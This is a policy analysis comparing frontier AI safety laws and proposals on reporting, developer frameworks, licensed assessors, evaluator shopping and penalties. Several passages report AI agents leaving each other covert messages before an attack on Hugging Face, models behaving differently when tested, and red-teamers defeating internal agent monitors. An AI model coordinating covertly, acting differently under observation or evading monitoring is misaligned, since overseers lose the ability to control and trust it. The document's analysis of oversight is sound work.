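A also doesn't have to explain why it decided to release the model. Its framework describes how it makes such decisions in general, and its transparency report summarises the evidence, but readers have to infer how that evidence led to the decision. Suppose tests show that the model helps beginners complete 30 percent of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. A might release it because it considers 30 percent harmless, or because it trusts its filters to block such requests. An outsider checking the decision would need to know which, to decide whether to examine the biology or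 try to defeat the filters.

Anthropic's proposal comes closer to requiring developers to give their reasons. Developers would have to explain in a system card how the new model changes their earlier risk assessment. Their regular risk reports would have to include enough public information for a reader to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

### Deployment and retirement

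Once customers are using the model, A has to report critical safety incidents. California gives it 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text also sets 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by waiting to finish its own investigation.

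A short reporting deadline is most useful when other developers have the same weakness. If one developer reports a problem after three days instead of 15, another could have 12 more days to fix it, provided officials pass on the warning. But early reports are often incomplete or wrong, so California and Illinois allow developers to amend them.

Incident reports can be very brief. According to IRMI, New York's reporting form will require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. California requires the same information. Arnold and Llerena want officials to have the power to investigate further, because they often won't know what to ask until after a serious event. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to keep systematic logs of agents' misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least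 review the company's investigation. These logs would also record near misses, which current incident definitions mostly leave out.

Risk reports give a broader picture than incident reports. Anthropic proposes that developers publish one at least every six months, covering the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Since the deadline doesn't depend on a model release, staff have less reason to rush the assessment. But only two months passed between the first message OpenAI's agents left and the attack on Hugging Face, so the whole episode could have fallen between two reports. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress speeds up.

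Employees may know about problems that their company leaves out of its reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill extends whistleblower protections, but amendments removed contractors. Anthropic's proposal includes contractors. Under the engrossed Illinois text, large developers must let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and must send those staff monthly updates. Directors see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. CSIS lists RAISE as an exception to the general pattern of protecting whistleblowers.

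These protections work best when someone knows about a danger and the company is hiding it. In Illinois, an employee who reports a danger to the authorities must have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial. Someone who noticed agents leaving each other odd messages in May might not have met that standard.

SB 53 doesn't require a separate report when a developer retires a model. After A withdraws the model in September 2029, it will probably keep a copy of the weights, which someone could still steal. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers storage, so A's duties continue after the withdrawal. If A redacted any documents it published, it must also keep the full versions for five years.

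### The duties compared

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share a template. The table shows the duties of large developers. The Illinois entries follow the engrossed text, and the FRONTIER Act entries follow the summary of the bill as introduced. The EU Code entries come from CSIS, except the recipient, which comes from Arnold and Llerena.

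| Law or proposal | During research | Published documents | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework; summaries of any internal-use assessments, normally every three months | Framework; transparency report at release | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Same framework as SB 53 | Framework; transparency report at release | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
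| SB 315 | Framework from 2028; summaries of any internal-use assessments, normally every three months | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Framework, risk assessment, safeguards and security | Framework, possibly redacted or summarised | Depends on severity | European AI Office |
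| FRONTIER Act | Framework that meets federal minimums; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | None given in the summary | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Anthropic's framework | Framework; security programme; tests for four named risks | Framework; system card; risk report every six months | 15 days | A designated agency |

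Each deadline applies only to what its text counts as an incident, which makes the deadlines harder to compare. If someone steals A's weights and nobody gets hurt, Anthropic's proposal requires A to report the theft within 15 days, while the three state laws don't require a report. The EU rules cover a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### Standards that developers write for themselves

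Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. Both states require developers to cover the same topics, but each developer decides what to promise under each topic.

Suppose untrained volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task 10 percent of the time without AI. Company A's framework requires strong safeguards for any model that raises their success rate to 20 percent, while Company B's requires them only at 40 percent. Each company trains a model that raises the rate to 30 percent. Company A has to spend two months building safeguards before releasing its model, but Company B can lawfully release immediately.

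Even a developer's own rules can be ambiguous, and outsiders have trouble showing a breach when the developer also explains what the rules meant. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cyber capabilities. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any such model, or only for one that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it meant the second, and that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy.

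A developer can also limit which models its framework covers. In its framework for the California and EU laws, OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has released. It assesses internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight. A competitor could promise to assess every internal model and take on much more work under the same law.

Developers can change their frameworks too. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. Developer B could apparently weaken its framework on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the change at the end of the month. B's transparency report might contain a hint of the change, but until then readers would be comparing the report with a framework that B no longer followed.

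The FRONTIER Act would narrow these differences by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. If the minimum required strong safeguards at 25 percent in the laboratory example, B would have to lower its threshold from 40, and both companies would need safeguards for their 30 percent models. A could keep its stricter threshold of 20, so the two would still differ over a model that scored 22. The rule would also have to specify the test. Otherwise B could give its volunteers one hour while A gave its own a week, and B's model would look safer.

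There are good reasons to leave developers some freedom. The science of testing is young, and a bad test written into law could have companies preparing for the wrong danger for years. An agency can correct such mistakes faster than a legislature can, so there is a case for setting minimum requirements by regulation rather than statute.

### Redaction and undefined terms

Some secrecy makes the public safer. If A published exactly which biology questions got past its filters, it would help the people the filters are meant to stop. SB 53 lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. However, a company's most embarrassing test result may also be a genuine trade secret, so the law could let the company withhold it.

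Regulators may see no more than the public does. Under the engrossed Illinois text, the outside auditor gets unredacted material, but the developer can give state officials a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Anthropic would have an independent evaluator read the full risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers could use that opinion to judge the redactions without seeing the redacted material.

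When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the agreed scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore couldn't report on whether managers had responded properly to the warnings in May.

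Vague terms can hide as much as redactions do. If a law told developers to prevent "severe risks" without defining them, A might plan for accidents that kill 50 people while B considered only those that kill 10,000. The state laws avoid this by putting numbers in their definitions, but they still limit the duty to "foreseeable and material" risks. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, or ten deaths on average, two honest lawyers could disagree about whether the risk was material. California also leaves it to A to explain in its framework when an updated model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

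The FRONTIER Act's standard for adequate safeguards has a similar problem. It requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose A's and B's models each have a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an average loss of $10 billion. If A expects its model to bring $5 billion in benefits and B expects $20 billion, A fails and B passes, although their models are equally dangerous. B would also have a strong incentive to estimate its benefits optimistically.

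## Who checks the developers

Someone has to decide whether developer B's $20 billion estimate of its model's benefits is honest, and whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent. That could be B's own staff, an auditor B hires, a private body licensed by the government, or a government laboratory.

| Checker | Access | Main question | Who pays | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Everything | Is the model safe enough to use or release? | Developer | Managers who want to release hurry or overrule them |
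| Hired auditor | Records, staff and systems, on terms in a contract or law | Did the company follow its own framework? | Developer | A weak framework passes |
| Licensed private body | Unredacted records, staff and systems, under the FRONTIER Act | Do the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough? | Developer | Developers choose the gentlest assessor |
| Government laboratory | Whatever developers agree to share, unless a law requires more | What can the model do? | Taxpayers | Too few staff, too little access, or political pressure |

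B's own staff know the most, and every outside checker relies on records they keep. But their managers may gain by releasing early, as in the first game. An internal check can also fail without that pressure if the people who notice a problem never reach the people who can act on it, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Outsiders can most easily check whether a company kept its word. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire a third party each year for a compliance audit. The bill text on Representative Trahan's website bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records, although the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and could restrict note-taking. Within 30 days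 of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

In the earlier laboratory example, both models raised volunteers' success rate to 30 percent, a level at which A's framework required strong safeguards and B's didn't. If A builds its safeguards but finishes a promised test a month late, its auditor may have to report a deviation. B's auditor has no deviation to report, because B promised nothing for a model at this level. B can therefore get the cleaner report despite having weaker safeguards, even though both auditors did their jobs well.

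An adequacy assessment could catch B, because the assessor would ask whether B's 40 percent threshold is sensible. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two checks to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes a lot of work. Two competent auditors should also agree on whether A ran a test late, but they could easily disagree about the right threshold. A developer therefore has more to gain from choosing its assessor when the assessor is judging adequacy.

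### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act assigns adequacy assessments to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it would prescribe corrections. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO, and King notes that each would choose its own.

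The IVO could demand unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. Its work would cover internal use of those systems as well as their release. The developer could impose only confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. If the IVO couldn't see something important, it would have to disclose that in its report.

Suppose an IVO finishes a report on the giant, the invented $20 billion company from earlier, on March 1. The IVO sends it to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the giant to get a bad finding softened before the Under Secretary sees it. By March 15, the giant has to give the IVO its plans for carrying out the recommended corrections. The IVO has seven days to judge whether those plans are good enough, and by March 31 the giant must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish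 a redacted copy of the original report. The next report is due within six months. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to file a supplementary report.

An IVO can't force a large developer to make a correction. The fines in the bill's section on IVOs apply to failures such as not retaining an IVO, denying it access or not replying to it, but not to leaving a recommended correction undone. However, the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

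When an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The deadline runs from the IVO's determination, so an IVO could argue with its client for three weeks beforehand and still meet it.

#### A test that ignores cheap safeguards

The bill would require IVOs to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and this test is flawed even if B estimates its benefits honestly. Suppose B's model will bring $20 billion in benefits, with an expected loss of $10 billion from catastrophes. A $100 million safeguard would halve that loss, saving 50 times its cost. But the model already passes the test without the safeguard, so the safeguard isn't "necessary" in the bill's sense and the IVO has no duty to recommend it.

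A better standard would also depend on whether the developer could reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost. This would make the IVO's work easier too, because specialists in biological weapons or cybersecurity are better able to compare safeguards than to forecast a model's benefits to the whole economy.

#### What keeps an IVO honest

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail the standard. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't carry out. This gives IVOs a good reason to record their doubts.

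Courts would add little pressure on IVOs. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone can prove that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. There is a case for immunity, since no small firm could pay for a $1 trillion disaster and few would take the work if they might have to. But it leaves the loss of its licence as the main threat to a careless IVO, and catastrophes are too rare to expose carelessness quickly. If an IVO has four clients and each has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, the first catastrophe will take about 25 years on average.

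Officials would have to find bad work by checking it. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It doesn't require a different IVO to do them, so the Under Secretary would have to insist on one.

### Choosing the gentlest assessor

The idea behind IVOs goes back at least to April 2023, when, according to King, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In a regulatory market, the government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best ways to meet those goals. King expects competition to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and safety researchers, and to reward IVOs for doing good work. He argues that no developer wants an assessor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

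Developers probably don't want a slow independent verification organization (IVO), but many wouldn't want a strict one either. Slow work costs a developer money, and so does a demand for two more months of safeguards. A market will reward IVOs for serving their clients well, but strictness mostly benefits people who aren't paying the IVO.

Suppose a strict IVO would require those two months before releasing a model like A's or B's, while a lenient one would allow its release immediately. If A hires the strict IVO and B the lenient one, B releases its model two months earlier. The companies are back in the first game, except that they now choose an assessor instead of choosing whether to test. This is called evaluator shopping, and it can make a uniform rule ineffective even when both companies obey the law and can show a favourable report.

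If six very large developers share three IVOs equally, an IVO that loses one of them as a client loses half its income from the group. Its staff will know this when they write their reports, which can bias them even if no one offers a bribe. Research on credit ratings suggests that this pressure matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

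The number of IVOs creates a further problem. If there is only one, developers can't shop around for a lenient assessor, but it may not have the capacity to assess every developer. More IVOs would shorten the queue but give developers more choice of how strict an assessor to hire.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take and how independent they are. Its first report would be due a year after enactment. That would probably be before developers had to retain an IVO, since the requirement would start at least a year after the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence. This timing partly answers the complaint in amuse on X that the study would come too late.

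### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor shopping comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm, which they normally choose and pay. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

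The old system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor that filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

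The researchers changed four things for the treatment group:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

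In the group that kept the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution readings as within the legal limit. Under the new system, such false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80 percent. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully about plants that couldn't choose or pay them than about plants that could. This makes it hard to blame the old system's failures on a few dishonest auditors whom stricter licensing might have kept out.

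Because the four changes came as a package, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Back-checks would do little if plants could still rehire lenient auditors, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work. Other evidence from the study suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate benefit in the second year.

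#### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs greatly from the one they studied. But the conflict of interest is the same, and the FRONTIER Act resembles the old Gujarat system more than the new one. Although the Act has licences, qualifications and a threat of decertification, each developer chooses and pays its assessor. Fees can't depend on the result of a compliance audit, which helps, but a developer can still refuse to rehire an auditor whose findings it disliked.

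Congress could fix this by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a common fund like the one Anthropic suggested. With only three IVOs, some developers would still get a lenient one, but an IVO would no longer win clients by being lenient. Each assignment would probably have to last a few years, since a new IVO might need months to understand a developer's systems.

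Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, the colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, then compare the result with a legal limit. If an IVO and a back-checker each test A's model on 20 different volunteers, and its true success rate is 30 percent, their results will differ by at least 15 percentage points more than a third of the time by chance. An IVO that shaded its result by 15 points could easily escape notice. With 200 volunteers each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, but the test would cost far more. Back-checks of documents and computer tests would be easier, because a second assessor could use the same records and software.

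The penalty also has to be large enough. If an IVO can keep a $10 million client by writing a lenient report, and officials back-check one report in five, the IVO must expect to lose more than $50 million if caught. A small IVO with two clients might not have that much to lose. Officials could instead check every report, which would be impractical for 20,000 factories but possible for six developers.

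### Licences and registers in the states

California's governor signed two laws on outside AI assessors on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider an organization's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay the organization reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

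No developer has to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, described it as a voluntary framework. A developer might still want an IVO's report because, if someone later sues over harm, courts can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. This also gives developers a reason to prefer an assessor that is likely to approve.

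The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers from January 1, 2029, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to discourage auditors from trying to please a future employer.

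The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version as premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, Citizen Portal reported. A witness for the chamber warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust. The objection is fair because there is no established way yet to test whether a model will evade control, although the state can easily check whether an auditor owns shares in its client. The register could still make it easier to remove dishonest auditors while testing methods improve.

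The engrossed Illinois bill, by contrast, would require large developers to be audited every year from 2028. California's IVO criteria are due on January 1, 2028, and its register a year later, so firms that no state has vetted may carry out the first Illinois audits. A developer could then choose among these firms with even less public information about their quality.

### Evaluators inside the company

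An evaluator that sees only a finished model can miss much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested, in which case its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports the first two reasons.

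Anthropic has started to allow this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

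Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval.

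Close access seems to turn up problems. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes how one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from Redwood Research, found others. A compliance audit might have confirmed that both companies had monitoring without discovering how to get around it.

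#### Who controls the report

Evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who said both companies later sought significant control over publication. They said this was still true on October 5, although Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by October 8.

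Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve whole reports.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator that works for several developers could carry one's secrets to another, and a small nonprofit may be easier to steal from than a large company. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, although it believes nobody got sensitive information. But the facts a developer most wants to protect can be the same ones readers need to judge the risk. If each developer negotiates separately, two companies with embedded evaluators can end up telling the public very different amounts.

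An evaluator can also depend on a developer in less obvious ways. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, yet its Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as the attackers, which might share their blind spots. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reported that OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained the same.

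Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

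### The case for a government laboratory

If six developers each need a resident team of at least six people, that takes at least 36 specialists who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer. One proposal in the talks that Reuters described would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would protect trade secrets but make the shortage of specialists worse.

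The US government could employ the 36 itself. If each cost $500,000 a year including overheads, it would spend $18 million a year. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, according to King. The introduced bill left that out. Hiring is therefore a bigger obstacle than money, since the same people could probably earn much more at the companies they would be testing.

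A government laboratory has no clients to lose and can give every developer the same test. It can also use classified information about weapons that a private assessor may never see. A market of competing assessors makes more sense for thousands of companies than for six, which would be too few to support much competition.

But CAISI has no regulatory authority, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Voluntary access can be slow, as the UK's institute found after the Bletchley summit. A government may also go easy on a company it likes or be hard on one it doesn't. If a single laboratory uses a bad test, it will miss the same danger in every model, whereas one of several IVOs using different methods might catch it. Testing what a model can do also wouldn't show CAISI whether the developer's managers respond to warnings.

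King would keep licensing and enforcement with other officials and have CAISI supply shared test methods. CAISI could also play the role of Gujarat's engineering colleges by repeating some of each IVO's tests on every developer's models. The IVOs would still study the companies in depth, but they would know that someone with no stake in their fees might check the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Back-checks would depend on repeatable tests, so CAISI would first need to publish a standard procedure, including the number of volunteers and the hours they get. Without one, it couldn't tell whether an IVO had been lenient or had missed a problem by chance.

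## Penalties and powers to stop a model

Suppose an assessor discovers that B released its model without the month of biological tests it had promised in its framework. B has little reason to behave differently next time unless the penalty exceeds what it gained by releasing early, or someone can take the model off the market until B finishes the tests.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, B would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general could sue for it, as could any state attorney general who opts in, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Defying an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide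 turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, with no daily multiplier, and only the state attorney general can sue.

### What a fine costs a large developer

The giant, the invented company with $20 billion in sales last year, takes in about $55 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of the giant's sales.

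| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | $1 million a day, as a share of revenue | $10 million a day, as a share of revenue | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 73% | 730% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | $14 million | 7.3% | 73% | $150 million |
| $20 billion | $55 million | 1.8% | 18% | $600 million |
| $60 billion | $164 million | 0.6% | 6.1% | $1.8 billion |

Real developers are hard to place in this table because private companies rarely publish full accounts. Their revenue figures often come from leaks or from the companies themselves. Many of these figures are run rates, calculated by multiplying a recent month's sales by 12 on the assumption that sales will stay at that level.

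The table still casts doubt on the claim in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that a fine of $1 million a day is high enough to hurt even the largest companies. The fine would hurt a company with $500 million in revenue, but the giant could pay it every day for a year with less than 2 percent of its sales.

To deter a violation, though, a fine only has to exceed what the violation earns. Suppose the giant skips a month of tests, its new model raises sales by 10 percent, and half the extra revenue is left after running costs. Releasing early then earns it about $2.7 million a day for as long as the advantage lasts. The next table shows the minimum chance of getting caught at which the maximum fine for one 30-day violation outweighs the gain.

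| How long the advantage lasts | Gain | $1 million a day ($30 million) | $10 million a day ($300 million) | 3% of turnover ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $19 million | 64% | 6% | 3% |
| 30 days | $82 million | Fine is too small | 27% | 14% |
| One year | $1 billion | Fine is too small | Fine is too small | Fine is too small |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. If customers switch as soon as a rival releases a better model, a month's lead might be worth only a week or two of extra sales. If businesses build their software around the first good model and stay with it, the lead could bring in extra sales for years. The FRONTIER Act also reserves the $10 million rate for breaches of emergency orders. The fine for an ordinary skipped test is in the $1 million column, and it deters the giant only if the advantage is brief and the chance of getting caught is high.

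Prosecutors could increase the fine by counting several violations. If the giant skipped the tests, published a false report about them and withheld records from its assessor, it could be fined up to $90 million for three violations over 30 days. That is slightly more than a month's gain, so it would deter the giant only if getting caught were nearly certain. The daily rate also makes long concealment more expensive, with a fine of up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. But the giant could stop the daily fines by quietly running the tests a month late.

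A fixed fine is much harder on a small company. The start-up from the earlier example has earned $30 million in three years, and a single 30-day violation could cost it all of that. A fine based on a percentage of turnover can be too small to deter the same company. Three percent of its average yearly revenue is $300,000, so the EU's €15 million alternative would apply. If investors value the company at $10 billion and a month's lead adds 1 percent to that value, its owners gain $100 million, far more than the fine.

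A fine based on last year's turnover also lags behind the current sales of a fast-growing business. If the giant earned $20 billion last year but now sells at a rate of $60 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine is still $600 million, less than four days of current sales. Anthropic proposes penalties that scale with global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. This would help with large companies, especially if the law used revenue from the most recent 12 months. For a start-up with few sales, a fine based on spending or on the value of the head start would make more sense, although a court would find the value of the head start hard to estimate.

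### Enforcement under SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Both laws are too new to test these calculations. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so California had had eleven months to enforce it by early December. The AI Act let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began, so the Commission had had four months.

It is easy to check that a company has written a framework for these laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but harder to establish whether the company follows it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, California's attorney general would have to prove, against OpenAI's own interpretation, that its framework required extra safeguards for that model. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. A prosecutor with a small staff could reasonably decide to work on other cases, so the number of fines is a poor measure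 of how well developers comply.

### Tests before release

A power to hold back the model would change B's choice more than most of these fines, because B can't profit from an early release that the law prevents. The main proposals differ on whether anyone outside the company should have that power before release.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the strongest models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation once the office has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. CAISI couldn't block the release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

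Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that this "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. She also points out that the deadline makes it weakest when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI can evaluate two models in 30 days and five arrive at once, developers can lawfully release three of them without a finished evaluation. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to submit its model during a busy month.

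The deadline protects developers from an office that holds up a safe model by doing nothing. Khan suggests a fair compromise in which a missed deadline would give CAISI a limited extension, rather than automatically allowing the developer to proceed. If the extension were 30 days, a company could still plan for the longest possible wait.

A House bill introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the reviewers more power. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But the bill has the same weakness, because developers could release the model anyway if the government failed to finish on time.

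Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different condition in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would prohibit a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or deployed without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day. Because this is a minimum, a court could set a fine large enough to deter a very large developer.

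According to Biometric Update, the bill requires developers to take part in the tests before deploying a model, but doesn't require a particular score. B could hand over everything, receive an alarming risk report and still release its model. The bill also covers publishing a model's weights, which matters because no later order can undo that.

The best remedy for a skipped test may be a rule that a developer can't release its model until the required evidence is complete. Officials would only have to check that the tests had been done and the report submitted, without judging how dangerous the model was. They would still have to decide separately what to do about a bad result.

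### Emergency orders

Tests before release can miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model, so several proposals would let the government stop it after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A referral from an independent verification organization could lead to such an order.

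Suppose the Secretary makes a preliminary finding against the giant's model on March 1. The giant normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A provisional order then lasts 45 days, until April 15. To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary must issue a final order based on a written finding. That order expires 90 days later, on July 14, unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding.

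A large developer that receives an order can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify it. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and from there to the appeals court. Each order must explain its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger passes. Congress gets a copy of every order.

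This power doesn't fit B's case well. If B skipped its biological tests, officials may have no evidence that its model is dangerous, because those tests would have provided it. The Secretary couldn't easily find an imminent risk, and B would face only the smaller fine. A developer could therefore fare worse if it runs a test that reveals a danger than if it skips the test.

One option in Anthropic's June framework would let an agency ban a developer from deploying further models until it completed missing reports or replaced an unqualified evaluator. The agency could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

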